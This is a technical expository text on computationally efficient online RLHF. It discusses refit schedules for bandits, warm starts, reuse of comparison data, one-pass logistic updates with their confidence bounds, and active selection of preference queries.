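Here K is the number of actions, the gap is how far an action's predicted reward falls below the best one, and γ grows with the square root of the amount of data. With four candidate responses and γ = 20, a response rated 0.3 below the best has a 10% chance of being selected. As γ grows, the algorithm explores less.

For a finite set F of possible reward functions, the regret is at most of order √(KT log|F|), apart from very small factors, and no algorithm can improve on this rate. The proof also covers more frequent refits, but the guarantee does not improve.

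If the developer knows T in advance, O(log log T) refits are enough. One such schedule ends epoch m after 2T^(1 − 1/2ᵐ) rounds. When T is a million, it refits after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds. The intervals can be this long because the reward lost per round shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the amount of data used in the last refit. The second epoch has about 61,000 rounds and uses a model fitted to 2,000 rounds of data, so it loses about 61,000/√2,000 ≈ 1,400, up to a constant. The later epochs are longer but use better models, and by the same calculation none of them loses more.

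That schedule is less attractive in practice than its total regret suggests, because users would interact with a model trained on data from the first 2,000 rounds until there was over 30 times as much data. The analysis also assumes that prompts always come from the same distribution and that the set of possible reward functions contains the true one.

Refitting rarely can be worthwhile even when training is fast. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) argue that the bottleneck in deployed bandit systems is often the update, which may involve data pipelines, privacy checks and human approval. Their algorithms refit O(log log T) times over T rounds, on a fixed schedule. Between refits, the algorithms keep updating statistics that need no feedback, such as the information matrix, and use them to choose actions. Yu and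 Oh also extend the method to rewards that pass through a known non-linear function.

An algorithm that refits only a few times can still require a lot of computation. One earlier algorithm in Yu and Oh's comparison also refits O(log log T) times, but its running time grows at least as fast as Tᵈ because it divides the feature space into a fine grid.

A guarantee that grows with √K, where K is the number of possible responses, is too weak for language models unless the learner chooses from a short list of samples. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) replaces K with a measure of how hard it is to explore the actions, and its algorithm still needs only O(log T) refits. Each refit uses only the data from the previous epoch, so no data point enters more than one refit. If the epochs double in length, each refit uses about half of the data collected so far. The algorithm chooses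 actions by the same rule throughout an epoch, so the data are independent samples from one distribution, as the fitting routine requires.

These results are for bandits that observe rewards directly. In a 2026 talk with the same main title, Zhang listed an extension to RLHF as an open problem.

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) achieves the optimal regret rate for learning from comparisons. It uses an online regression routine, which makes a prediction in every round and then learns from the result, but efficient routines of this kind exist only for some types of model. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) uses an offline regression routine instead. Its regret is Õ(K√T) for K actions and Õ(√(dT)) for continuous action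 spaces, where Õ ignores logarithmic factors.

The guarantee allows general preferences, including cyclic ones. It bounds the best-response regret, which in each round compares the learner with the strongest possible challenger. If that challenger would beat each of the learner's two responses 60% of the time, the round adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the regret.

Saha and Schapire present this as a gain in computational efficiency, but their main guarantees are about regret and do not limit the number of refits. Using an offline routine does not by itself make refits rare. Zhang's talk lists two earlier algorithms for ordinary rewards that call an offline routine T times, once per round on average. The O(log T) results therefore support infrequent refitting in general but do not prove that it works for preference data.

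### Starting from the previous parameters

A refit can also start from the previous solution (a warm start). For a linear reward model with fixed features, this changes only how long the refit takes. The loss is convex, so with a little regularisation an optimiser reaches the same solution from any starting point.

How much time a warm start saves depends on how often the model is refit. After t comparisons, one more moves the solution by roughly 1/t, which is already about the optimiser's target accuracy. A warm-started refit after every comparison therefore takes a roughly constant number of steps instead of O(log t). Each step still processes all t comparisons, so the total time over T comparisons falls only from O(T² log T) to O(T²). If the dataset has doubled since the last refit, the solution moves by roughly 1/√t, and a warm start saves about half the steps.

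Neural networks do not have this safety. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they converged, then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers trained on all the data from random initial weights. The table gives accuracy on new images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. SGD and Adam are common optimisers.

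| Model | Optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer ResNet | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network | SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network | Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The ResNets, a type of deep image network, fitted their training data equally well from either start, so the loss of accuracy appeared only on new images. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost less than one percentage point. A ResNet trained with Adam lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 but 0.1 on a set of photographed house numbers. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000 and retrained after each batch, the accuracy gap between the two starts widened as more data arrived.

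They found no easy way to fix the problem by tuning. Some combinations of batch size and learning rate let warm-started networks match randomly initialised ones, but training then took as long as it did from a random start, and the networks seemed to have forgotten what they learned in the first phase. Regularisation narrowed the gap but did not close it, and stopping the first phase after a few epochs did not prevent the damage.

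Ash and Adams found that a method called shrink and perturb closed the gap while still training faster than a random start. Before each refit, the developer multiplies all the weights by a number between zero and one and adds a little random noise. Smaller multipliers tended to improve accuracy but lengthen training. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) used 0.4 as the multiplier and added freshly drawn initial weights multiplied by 0.1.

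It is unclear how much of this applies to reward models. A reward model trained "from scratch" normally starts from a pre-trained language model, and Ash and Adams stress that their results do not contradict the known benefits of pre-training. Shrinking every weight towards zero would also damage the pre-trained model, so a developer would presumably have to move the weights part of the way back to their pre-trained values instead.

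In the closest test on language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi compared three starting points for each new round of policy training: the original model, the latest policy, and a blend of the latest policy's weights with those it had started from. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest one did not recover after over-optimising in the second round. The blend improved steadily on average, but it did not catch up with restarting and could not rescue badly over-optimised runs. These failures came from optimising a flawed reward, which is not the problem Ash and Adams studied, but in both cases earlier training limited what later training could achieve.

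A warm start also saves little when each refit is a single epoch over all the data, as is usual for reward models, because there are no extra passes to cut. It also risks overfitting if the developer repeats that epoch every round, since after 14 rounds the model would have trained on the first batch 14 times. To reduce the work, the developer has to train on fewer comparisons.

### Using only some of the comparisons

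If the rounds are equal in size, training only on the latest one keeps the compute per round constant. Training on a sample of the same size drawn from all the rounds so far takes as much compute, but the developer must keep the old data.

Wolf and colleagues tested all three options with instructions from AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting for research on human feedback. In each of four iterations, the policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labeller. They then trained a much smaller reward model for five epochs, and the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The smaller reward model had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others. It started from the same language model every time, so the experiment did not test warm starts. They repeated most configurations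 with eight random seeds, but completed only four for the version that used just the latest data and restarted the policy from the original model.

They measured true reward with the 7-billion-parameter model and compared policies at equal KL divergence from the original model. Training on all the data gave the highest true reward, with the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. Training on the sample came second, slightly ahead of training on the latest round alone. The same order appeared as early as the second iteration. All three did much better than a single iteration. Their true reward stayed positive at divergences above about 200, where the single iteration's collapsed and became negative.

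The paper calls the benefit of using all the data dramatic, but this is based partly on comparisons in which the policy's starting point also differed. The worst combination used a sample of the data and continued from the latest policy. When every policy restarted from the original model, the options that used less compute followed a similar curve to using all the data but performed somewhat worse.

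In the fourth iteration, the reward model trained on all the data had 4,000 comparisons, while the other two had 1,000 each. Most of its advantage probably came from having more data, because replacing some new comparisons with old ones at a fixed size made little difference. Ensuring each instruction appeared only once in the sample also helped only slightly.

Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the old reward models instead of the old data. They trained one reward model on each round's data, then averaged either the models' scores or their parameters. With 70 million parameters, neither method clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as training on all the data by the fourth round. But combining scores in either way requires running every reward model during policy training, so the computation needed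 for scoring grows with each round.

The experiment was too small to be conclusive for large projects. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons roughly halves the statistical error, but a project that collects 200,000 comparisons a week may gain less from its older ones. Four rounds are also too few for the savings to matter much, because using all the data required only 2.5 times as much training as using the latest round. Over 100 rounds it would require 50 times as much, and a fixed-size sample would contain only 1% of each round's comparisons. The simulated labeller's preferences and the instructions also stayed the same throughout. Real users change their minds and ask about new things, so old comparisons become a worse guide to current preferences, though they become more useful for covering topics that the latest round misses.

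A developer who refits on all the data each time the dataset doubles has less reason to discard data, since these refits process less than twice as many comparisons in total as training on each round alone. The doubling schedule can leave out recent comparisons, while training on only the latest round leaves out older ones. In week 13 of the Llama 2 project, the doubling schedule would have left Meta with a model fitted to 640,000 comparisons, all at least three weeks old, and training on the latest round would have left it with one fitted to 211,000 new comparisons.

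One can combine them by refitting on all the data each time the dataset doubles and training the current model only on new comparisons between refits. The full refits process fewer than 2T comparisons and the updates at most T, so the total stays below 3T however often the model is updated. Researchers at Google DeepMind have compared periodic refits with incremental updates on language models. Between refits, the accuracy of the combined scheme depends on how much a model can learn from processing a comparison only once.

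## Updating the reward model from each comparison once

In a one-pass update, the learner adjusts the reward model using the newest comparison and a fixed-size summary of the earlier ones, then deletes the comparison, so the computation per update stays constant. Such a summary is exact for least squares but only approximate for the logistic loss, so the learner may lose some accuracy. Li and colleagues propose a one-pass method for online RLHF that loses little accuracy. It adapts an update developed for a simpler problem, the logistic bandit.

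### From logistic bandits to preferences

In a logistic bandit, the learner picks one action with feature vector x and sees a success, such as a click, with probability σ(x·θ), and a failure otherwise. A comparison has the same form, with the feature difference z in place of x and a win for the first response in place of a success. A method that estimates θ from clicks can therefore also estimate it from preferences.

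Filippi and colleagues published the first algorithm for this problem in 2010. It applies to generalised linear bandits, a wider family in which the expected outcome can be any known increasing function of x·θ. The algorithm refits θ to all the data in every round, and its regret bound is proportional to κ√T.

Jun, Bhargava and Nowak (2017), in *Scalable Generalized Linear Bandits*, made the time and memory per round constant by using the online Newton step, which divides each gradient by the accumulated curvature of the past losses. That curvature depends on the slope of the logistic function at each reward difference, but the online Newton step uses the smallest possible slope, 1/κ, for every comparison. If κ is 57, this slope is 0.018, whereas the actual slope at a reward difference of 0.8 is 0.21. The method then counts only about a twelfth of the information in such a comparison, so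 it takes steps that are too large and must allow for larger errors. The regret guarantee is again proportional to κ√T.

Meanwhile, better analysis improved the regret bounds for algorithms that use refits. In *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020), Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes proved that one such algorithm has regret of order √(T/κ⋆), where κ⋆ is the inverse slope at the best action. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

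*Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2022) achieved the same regret with constant memory and O(log t) time in round t. *Online (Multinomial) Logistic Bandit* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) reduced the time per round to a constant. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the wider family of generalized linear models and removed a factor of √(log T) from the regret. The table ignores logarithms in the regret and factors that depend on the number of features.

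| Algorithm | Estimate | Regret | Time in round t | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues | Refit | κ√T | O(t) or more | O(t) |
| Jun and colleagues | One-pass | κ√T | O(1) | O(1) |
| Abeille and colleagues | Refit | √(T/κ⋆) | O(t) or more | O(t) |
| Faury and colleagues | One-pass | √(T/κ⋆) | O(log t) | O(1) |
| Zhang and Sugiyama | One-pass | √(T/κ⋆) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Zhang and colleagues | One-pass | √(T/κ⋆) | O(1) | O(1) |

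A large κ⋆ reduces the regret in a logistic bandit because regret there measures lost successes, and when the best actions succeed almost every time, mistaking one for another loses very few. In online RLHF, regret measures lost reward, so this benefit does not carry over, although the method of estimating θ does.

### Why a quadratic can stand in for the old comparisons

Suppose there is one feature, and 100 comparisons with z = 1, of which the first response won 60. The total loss is smallest at θ = 0.405, where σ(θ) = 0.6. Its curvature there is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. Around the minimum, the loss rises by about ½ × 24 × (distance)². At a distance of 0.2, which is roughly the statistical error of the estimate, this formula gives a rise of 0.480, and the true rise is 0.473. The learner can discard the 100 comparisons, keep only 0.405 and 24, and still calculate almost exactly how well any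 plausible θ fits the old data.

The approximation improves as data accumulate. More comparisons narrow the range of plausible values, and over a narrower range the curvature changes less.

A quadratic approximates the loss for a single comparison poorly far from the point where the two are matched. With z = 1 and a win for the first response, the quadratic that matches the loss at θ = 0 reaches its minimum at θ = 2 and then rises to 1.32 at θ = 5, while the true loss keeps falling and is 0.007 there. Faury and colleagues describe this as the flat tails of the logistic loss. They therefore summarise the past losses with a quadratic and keep the newest loss as it is.

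With d features, the curvature is a matrix:

ℋₜ = λI + Σ σ′(zᵢ·θᵢ₊₁) zᵢzᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons before the current one, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, and θᵢ₊₁ is the estimate just after the learner processed comparison i. The matrix resembles the information matrix V but weights each comparison by the slope σ′. The learner computes each slope when the comparison arrives and never revises it, because revising it would require the old comparisons.

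The matrix defines the local norm, a way to measure the length of a vector v:

‖v‖_ℋ = √(vᵀℋv)

A change in θ has a large local norm ‖·‖_ℋ if it alters reward differences that earlier comparisons have determined precisely. The past losses are approximately ½‖θ − θₜ‖²_ℋ plus a constant, where θₜ is the current estimate.

### Two ways to add the newest comparison

Faury and colleagues choose the next estimate by solving

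θₜ₊₁ = the allowed θ that minimises ℓₜ(θ) + (1/2η)‖θ − θₜ‖²_ℋ

The first term is the loss for the newest comparison, and the second penalises disagreement with the old ones. When the step size η is 1, the past losses have their natural weight. A larger η gives them less weight and allows bigger steps. Updates that balance the newest loss against the distance from the current estimate are called online mirror descent. This one is an implicit update, because its solution appears on both sides of the equation that defines it and has no closed form.

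An optimiser needs O(log t) steps to reach accuracy 1/t, and each step uses only the newest comparison and the matrix. Li and colleagues point out that the total time is therefore O(T log T), which is no faster than fitting the model once at the end.

For comparisons between two responses, this logarithm hardly matters. The gradient of the newest loss always points along z, so if the solution lies inside the allowed region, it equals θₜ plus a scalar times ℋₜ⁻¹z. The learner computes ℋₜ⁻¹z once, then finds the scalar with a few steps of root-finding. With 4,096 features, the matrix calculation takes tens of millions of operations, while each root-finding step takes about ten.

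A more serious drawback of the implicit update was that the proof of its guarantee requires the slopes to be similar at all allowed values of θ. The basic algorithm of Faury and colleagues therefore starts with a number of forced-exploration rounds proportional to κ. In their simulations, these rounds would have lasted longer than the whole experiment, so Faury and colleagues added a version that tests each observation and sets it aside if the slopes differ by more than a factor of two. At most about κ observations can fail this test, and none did in the simulations.

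Zhang and Sugiyama replaced the newest loss with an approximation that gives a closed-form solution. The usual choice in online mirror descent is a straight line through the loss at θₜ, but this ignores the curvature of the newest loss. They use the second-order expansion instead:

ℓₜ(θ) ≈ ℓₜ(θₜ) + g·(θ − θₜ) + ½σ′(z·θₜ)·(z·(θ − θₜ))²

Here g is the gradient of the loss at θₜ. The last term and the summary of the past are both quadratic in θ − θₜ, so the learner can merge them into one quadratic with the matrix ℋₜ + ησ′(z·θₜ)zzᵀ. The remaining gradient term is linear, so the minimum has a simple formula. Li and colleagues apply this update to feature differences.

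The expansion brings back the problem of flat tails, because it is a quadratic approximation of a single loss and is accurate only near θₜ. Once ℋₜ is large, the penalty for moving away from θₜ keeps the new estimate in that region. While there are few comparisons, λ has to keep it there, which is part of the reason the proof by Li and colleagues needs a large λ.

### One update, line by line

The learner starts with θ₁ = 0 and ℋ₁ = λI. When a comparison (z, y) arrives, it carries out five steps.

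1. Compute the gradient g = (p − y)z, where p = σ(z·θₜ) is the predicted probability that the first response wins.
2. Form the temporary matrix ℋ̃ = ℋₜ + ηp(1 − p)zzᵀ, which includes the curvature of the newest loss at the old estimate.
3. Take the step θ′ = θₜ − ηℋ̃⁻¹g.
4. If θ′ is longer than the bound B, replace it with the closest allowed point, measuring distance with ℋ̃. The result is θₜ₊₁.
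5. Store ℋₜ₊₁ = ℋₜ + σ′(z·θₜ₊₁)zzᵀ and delete the comparison.

The learner uses the curvature at the old estimate in step 2 because it has not yet computed the new one. By step 5 it has computed θₜ₊₁, so it discards the temporary matrix and records the curvature at the new estimate.

Because g is a multiple of z, the first three steps reduce to one formula:

θ′ = θₜ + η(y − p)·ℋₜ⁻¹z / (1 + ηp(1 − p)·zᵀℋₜ⁻¹z)

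The size of the step depends on how surprising the label is, through y − p, and on how uncertain the estimate is in the direction of z, through ℋₜ⁻¹. Suppose ℋₜ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, η = 1, and the learner gives each response a 50% chance of winning. A win for the first response moves θ by 0.005 if z = (1, 0) and by 0.4 if z = (0, 1). Ordinary gradient descent would take steps of the same size in both cases.

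Steps also get smaller as data accumulate, because ℋₜ only grows. This suits preferences that stay the same, but the model adapts slowly if they change.

"Constant time" means that the number of operations per update does not depend on t, though it does depend on d. If the learner stores the inverse of ℋₜ and updates it directly, one update without projection takes about 4d² operations. For d = 4,096 this is 67 million, as many as a refit to about 460 comparisons with cached features, if each optimiser step halves the error. The projection in step 4, needed only when a step leaves the allowed region, takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 69 billion, as many as a refit to some 235,000 comparisons. Both figures are far below the 26 trillion operations needed to compute the features of one comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model. The stored inverse occupies 67 megabytes, as much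 as 4,096 cached comparisons.

*Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces these computational demands by compressing the matrix to its most important directions. The projected update then becomes a one-dimensional root-finding problem. The regret guarantee stays close to the original if a few directions hold most of the curvature, and worsens as the compression discards more curvature.

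### A worked example

This example uses one feature, λ = η = 1, a starting estimate of 0 and no projection. In the first comparison, z = 1 and the first response wins. In the second comparison, z = 2 and the first response loses.

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference z and label y | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Predicted probability p | 0.500 | 0.690 |
| Gradient g | −0.500 | 1.380 |
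| Temporary curvature ℋ̃ | 1.250 | 2.096 |
| New estimate | 0.400 | −0.258 |
| Stored curvature ℋ | 1.240 | 2.176 |

The first step is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The predicted reward difference for the second comparison is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the first response has a predicted 69% probability of winning. It loses, and the estimate falls by 1.380/2.096 = 0.658.

A refit would minimise the two logistic losses plus the penalty θ²/2. The next table compares it with three one-pass updates.

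| Method | Estimate after both comparisons |
|---|---|
| Refit on both comparisons | −0.224 |
| Implicit update | −0.226 |
| Update with the second-order expansion | −0.258 |
| Update with a straight-line approximation | −0.684 |

The straight-line version skips the temporary matrix and multiplies the gradient by the inverse of ℋₜ alone, so it moves much too far. Adding the curvature of the newest loss removes most of the error. The implicit update has even less error, and with root-finding it takes only slightly more computation than the closed form, so it is worth considering for a linear reward model. The closed form is simpler to analyse and needs no inner loop.

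The result of a one-pass update depends on the order of the comparisons. If the learner processes the second comparison first, the closed-form update ends at −0.192 instead of −0.258, whereas the refit gives −0.224 in either order. With two comparisons, this difference is large relative to the estimate, but it shrinks as the matrix grows and the steps become small.

### How far the estimate can be from the truth

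A learner that uses its reward model to choose the next comparison, or to be cautious about poorly tested responses, needs to know how wrong the model might be. Write θ⋆ for the true weights. Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every t at once:

‖θₜ − θ⋆‖_ℋ ≤ βₜ, where βₜ is of order √d·(log(t/δ))²

The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form a confidence set, an ellipsoid around the current estimate that is narrow in directions that many informative comparisons have tested. For any feature difference z, the inequality implies that the error in the predicted reward difference is at most βₜ·√(zᵀℋₜ⁻¹z).

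The radius βₜ depends on the bounds B and L but not on κ. The guarantee requires particular values of η and λ, and with thousands of features these values are too large for the bound to be informative.

The proof begins with the fact that each new estimate minimises the merged quadratic. A lower bound on the curvature of the logistic loss turns this into a statement about distances, and when the learner adds these statements up over all rounds, most of the distances cancel. What remains is, roughly,

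‖θₜ₊₁ − θ⋆‖²_ℋ ≤ 2η Σ [ℓᵢ(θ⋆) − ℓᵢ(θᵢ₊₁)] − Σ ‖θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ‖²_ℋ + a constant

The first sum measures how much better the estimates fit the labels than the true weights do. The estimates can fit better because θᵢ₊₁ already takes label i into account. In the worked example, the first update reduces the loss on its own label from 0.69 to 0.51. If the sum stays small, the estimate must be close to θ⋆.

Standard probability bounds don't apply to the first sum, because θᵢ₊₁ depends on the label it is tested on. The proof therefore follows Zhang and Sugiyama and introduces a forecaster that uses only earlier labels. The forecaster averages the predicted probability over a Gaussian distribution of weights centered at θᵢ. The sum then splits into the forecaster's advantage over θ⋆ and the updated estimates' advantage over the forecaster.

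Zhang and colleagues bound the forecaster's advantage with a short argument. The ratio of the probability the forecaster gave a label to the label's true probability has an expected value of 1, whatever the forecaster predicts. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the product of these ratios over all rounds ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The logarithm of this product is the forecaster's total advantage, so with probability at least 1 − δ the advantage never exceeds log(1/δ), which is 4.6 for δ = 0.01. Zhang and Sugiyama's earlier bound grows as (log t)³.

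The updated estimates have a limited advantage over the forecaster because the forecaster's distribution over weights already covers the nearby values that the next update could reach. This advantage is at most of order d·log t plus a multiple of the squared steps, and the negative sum in the inequality above cancels the squared-step term.

With this proof, the radius grows with √(log t) instead of (log t)². At a million comparisons, √(log t) is 3.7 and (log t)² is 191, though the constants in the two bounds also differ. Zhang and colleagues analyse the same update rule as Li and colleagues, with different values of η and λ. Their result includes logistic outcomes as a special case, so the tighter bound applies to reward models trained on comparisons.

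### Is the one-pass estimate better than a refit?

Li and colleagues describe their method as statistically more efficient than maximum likelihood by a factor of at least √κ. They compare the two by measuring the error with V, the matrix that does not weight comparisons by their slope. Every slope is at least 1/κ, so an error measured with V is at most √κ times the same error measured with ℋ. The one-pass bound of about √d in the local norm therefore becomes about √(κd) when measured with V. They compare this with earlier bounds of κ√d for maximum likelihood.

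The difference would matter if it reflected the real accuracy of the two estimates. When Li and colleagues computed κ while training a reward model, it averaged about 172, which has a square root of about 13. A κ of 172 corresponds to a pair whose better response wins 99.4% of the time.

But the κ√d bounds come from older analyses of the refit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the linear dependence on κ in the original 2010 guarantee to "a loose analysis", and cite later work in which the refit's error does not depend on κ. Faury and colleagues give a confidence set without this dependence, whose radius is of order √(d·log t) when distance from the refit is measured with slope-weighted curvature. Converting that distance to V then multiplies the refit's radius by the same factor of √κ.

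| Estimate | Analysis | Error measured with V |
|---|---|---|
| Refit | Older | κ√d |
| Refit | Newer, with slope-weighted curvature | √(κd) |
| One-pass | Li and colleagues | √(κd) |

Zhang and Sugiyama prove a bound without κ for both estimates in the same paper, and the two radii grow at the same rate in d and t. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, their guarantee for active data collection has the same dependence on κ as that of an earlier method that uses refits. The gain of √κ therefore comes from comparing a new analysis with an old one. The one-pass update does improve on earlier constant-time methods, such as that of Jun and colleagues, which use the worst-case slope in their steps.

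A one-pass update could hardly beat maximum likelihood by a large factor on a large dataset. Classical statistics shows that, when the model is correct and the number of features is fixed, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller error variance than maximum likelihood as the data grow. The one-pass estimate can match it if η = 1. For large t, each update shrinks the existing error by a fraction η/t and adds new noise in proportion to η/t. Working out where these two effects balance gives a variance of

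η²/(2η − 1)

times that of the refit. The factor is 1 for η = 1. The theory of Li and colleagues sets η to about BL + 1.35, which gives a factor of 1.5 for BL = 1 and 2.0 for BL = 2. With those settings, the one-pass learner would need 1.5 or 2 times as many comparisons to reach the accuracy of a refit. A developer who must pay for labels has good reason to try values of η closer to 1.

The refit also has better guarantees when the true weights are large. Zhang and colleagues note that the leading term of the best bounds for refits no longer depends on the length of θ, while their own bound still grows with roughly the square of that length. They attribute this to the one-pass update. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion (2023)* studies the same problem for refits and gives regret bounds in which κ appears only in a term that does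 not grow with √T.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They ran logistic bandits with true weights of length 3, 5 and 7, for which κ was 21, 137 and 963, and averaged the results over ten trials. An algorithm that refits in every round had the lowest regret but was the slowest. Their one-pass algorithm had modestly higher regret and took far less time. The method of Jun and colleagues was the fastest but had relatively large regret. On a similar problem with counts as outcomes, the one-pass algorithm used about a thousandth of the computation of the refitting one, again with modestly higher regret.

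These experiments compare whole algorithms, so part of the difference may come from how much each one explores. Still, they suggest that one pass over the data performs nearly as well as refitting when the features are fixed and the model is correct. The simulations also included RS-GLinCB, a 2024 algorithm that rarely refits. The one-pass algorithm did about as well or slightly better with less computation. The amount of computation it needed stayed constant as κ grew, while RS-GLinCB had to refit more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining one-pass estimates with rare updates to reduce computation further.

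### Choices among several responses

Labellers sometimes see more than two responses and either pick the best or rank them all. Li and colleagues leave rankings to future work, but most of the necessary theory already exists for a related problem in which a user chooses one item from a set.

The Bradley–Terry model extends to this case. The probability that a labeller picks a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses. If three responses have rewards of 2.0, 1.2 and 0, their probabilities of being picked are 63%, 28% and 9%. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. After the first response is removed, the second is picked over the third with a probability of 77%, so the full ranking in order of reward has a probability of 0.63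 × 0.77 ≈ 49%.

Each choice has a convex loss with a gradient and a curvature matrix, so the same five steps apply. A ranking of n responses requires n − 1 updates, or one update that sums their gradients and curvatures. The stored matrix remains d × d because all the responses share θ. Zhang and Sugiyama's model instead has a fixed list of K + 1 possible outcomes, such as "buy now" or "add to cart", and a separate weight vector for each outcome except one. This would suit labels with fixed categories, such as a win, a loss or a tie, but the matrix would be Kd × Kd.

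*Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Lee and Oh, 2025) gives a one-pass confidence bound of order √(d·log t) + B√d for choices from a set. The previous bound, B√d·log t·log K, grew with the number of options K. However, Zhang and colleagues question a step in the proof because it relies on a property of truncated Gaussian distributions that they think is unlikely to hold in general. Lee and Oh also present an algorithm based on maximum likelihood. Its regret bound holds at every T and depends only logarithmically on B, while the bound for their constant-time algorithm takes its best form only once T is large enough.

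## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The one-pass update produces an estimate θₜ of the reward weights and a matrix ℋ that records how much the comparisons have revealed in each direction. Li and colleagues use both to pick the final policy in passive data collection, the questions for labellers in active collection, and the responses for users in deployment. All three rules use the same measure of uncertainty. For a feature vector v, let

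u(v) = √(vᵀℋ⁻¹v)

Here u(v) is the inverse local norm of v. With high probability, the error in v·θₜ is at most β·u(v) for every v, where β is the radius of the confidence set.

### Passive collection

When the learner chooses neither the prompts nor the responses, its only decision is which policy to output at the end. Let Φ(π) be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy π gives. The policy's estimated value is Φ(π)·θₜ, and Li and colleagues subtract the largest error that this estimate is likely to contain:

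pessimistic value of π = Φ(π)·θₜ − β·u(Φ(π))

The learner outputs the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Suppose ℋ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, θₜ = (0.5, 0.8) and β = 0.5. A policy with average features (0, 1) has an estimated value of 0.8 but a pessimistic value of 0.3, because the learner has few comparisons in that direction. A policy with average features (1, 0) has an estimated value of 0.5 and a pessimistic value of 0.45, so the learner chooses this second policy.

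With high probability, the true value of every policy lies between its pessimistic value and 2β·u(Φ(π)) above it. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its own pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy π⋆. It follows that

SubOpt ≤ 2β·u(Φ(π⋆))

Up to logarithmic factors, β grows as √d, so the gap is of order √d·u(Φ(π⋆)). The bound does not depend on uncertainty about other policies. The gap shrinks as 1/√T if the comparisons keep testing the responses that π⋆ prefers, but it may not shrink at all if they never do. Zhu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on coverage when the dataset is fixed.

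The rule can overstate uncertainty when the data are comparisons, because ℋ contains only feature differences, whereas Φ(π) is an average of the features themselves. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has z = (0, 1) or its negative, so the labels provide no information about the first feature, and u stays large for both responses however many labels there are. But the first feature doesn't affect which response is better, because both have the same value for it. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed reference vector from Φ(π), and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. With (1, 0) as the reference, the best policy's uncertainty falls as labels arrive. Li and colleagues leave out the reference vector, but their proof also works with one, because it cancels when the learner compares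 two policies. The average features of the starting model's responses would be a natural reference.

Zhu and colleagues note that the rule may be impossible to apply directly to neural reward models. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a rough substitute, since it also keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Active collection

If the learner can choose its questions, it can fill the gaps in coverage itself. The rule is to ask about the prompt and the two responses whose feature difference has the largest uncertainty:

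(x, a, a′) = the triple that maximises u(φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′))

Zhu and colleagues suggested this rule in a remark. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) analysed a version that refits the reward model after every label. Li and colleagues keep the rule but replace the refit with the one-pass update. After T labels, the learner averages all its past estimates of θ and outputs the policy that picks the response with the highest reward under that average. The policy's sub-optimality gap is of order d√(κ/T), with no term for coverage.

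To see why, take any prompt and let z be the feature difference between the best response and the one the final policy picks. The reward lost on this prompt is at most the error in the estimate of z's reward difference, because the policy rated its own choice at least as highly. In round t, that error was at most β·u(z). The learner asked about the most uncertain comparison available in that round, zₜ, so u(z) was at most u(zₜ). Averaging over rounds gives

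reward lost ≤ (β/T) Σ u(zₜ)

The sum cannot grow quickly, because each question about an uncertain direction makes that direction less uncertain. It is at most of order √(κdT), and multiplying by β/T gives a bound of order d√(κ/T).

Das and colleagues need to average their estimates because they recompute every slope in their matrix after each refit, so the uncertainty u(z) about a given z can rise from one round to the next. Li and colleagues only add to their matrix, so u(z) can only fall, and the same argument gives the same bound for the last estimate alone. A developer who uses the one-pass update can therefore use the last estimate instead of the average, which gives the poor early estimates as much weight as the late ones.

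For language models, the bound describes how the gap shrinks but is of little use for estimating its size. With 4,096 features and the κ of about 172 that Li and colleagues measured, d√(κ/T) falls below 1 only after about 2.9 billion comparisons. Das and colleagues believe that the factor √κ is unavoidable when the gap measures lost reward.

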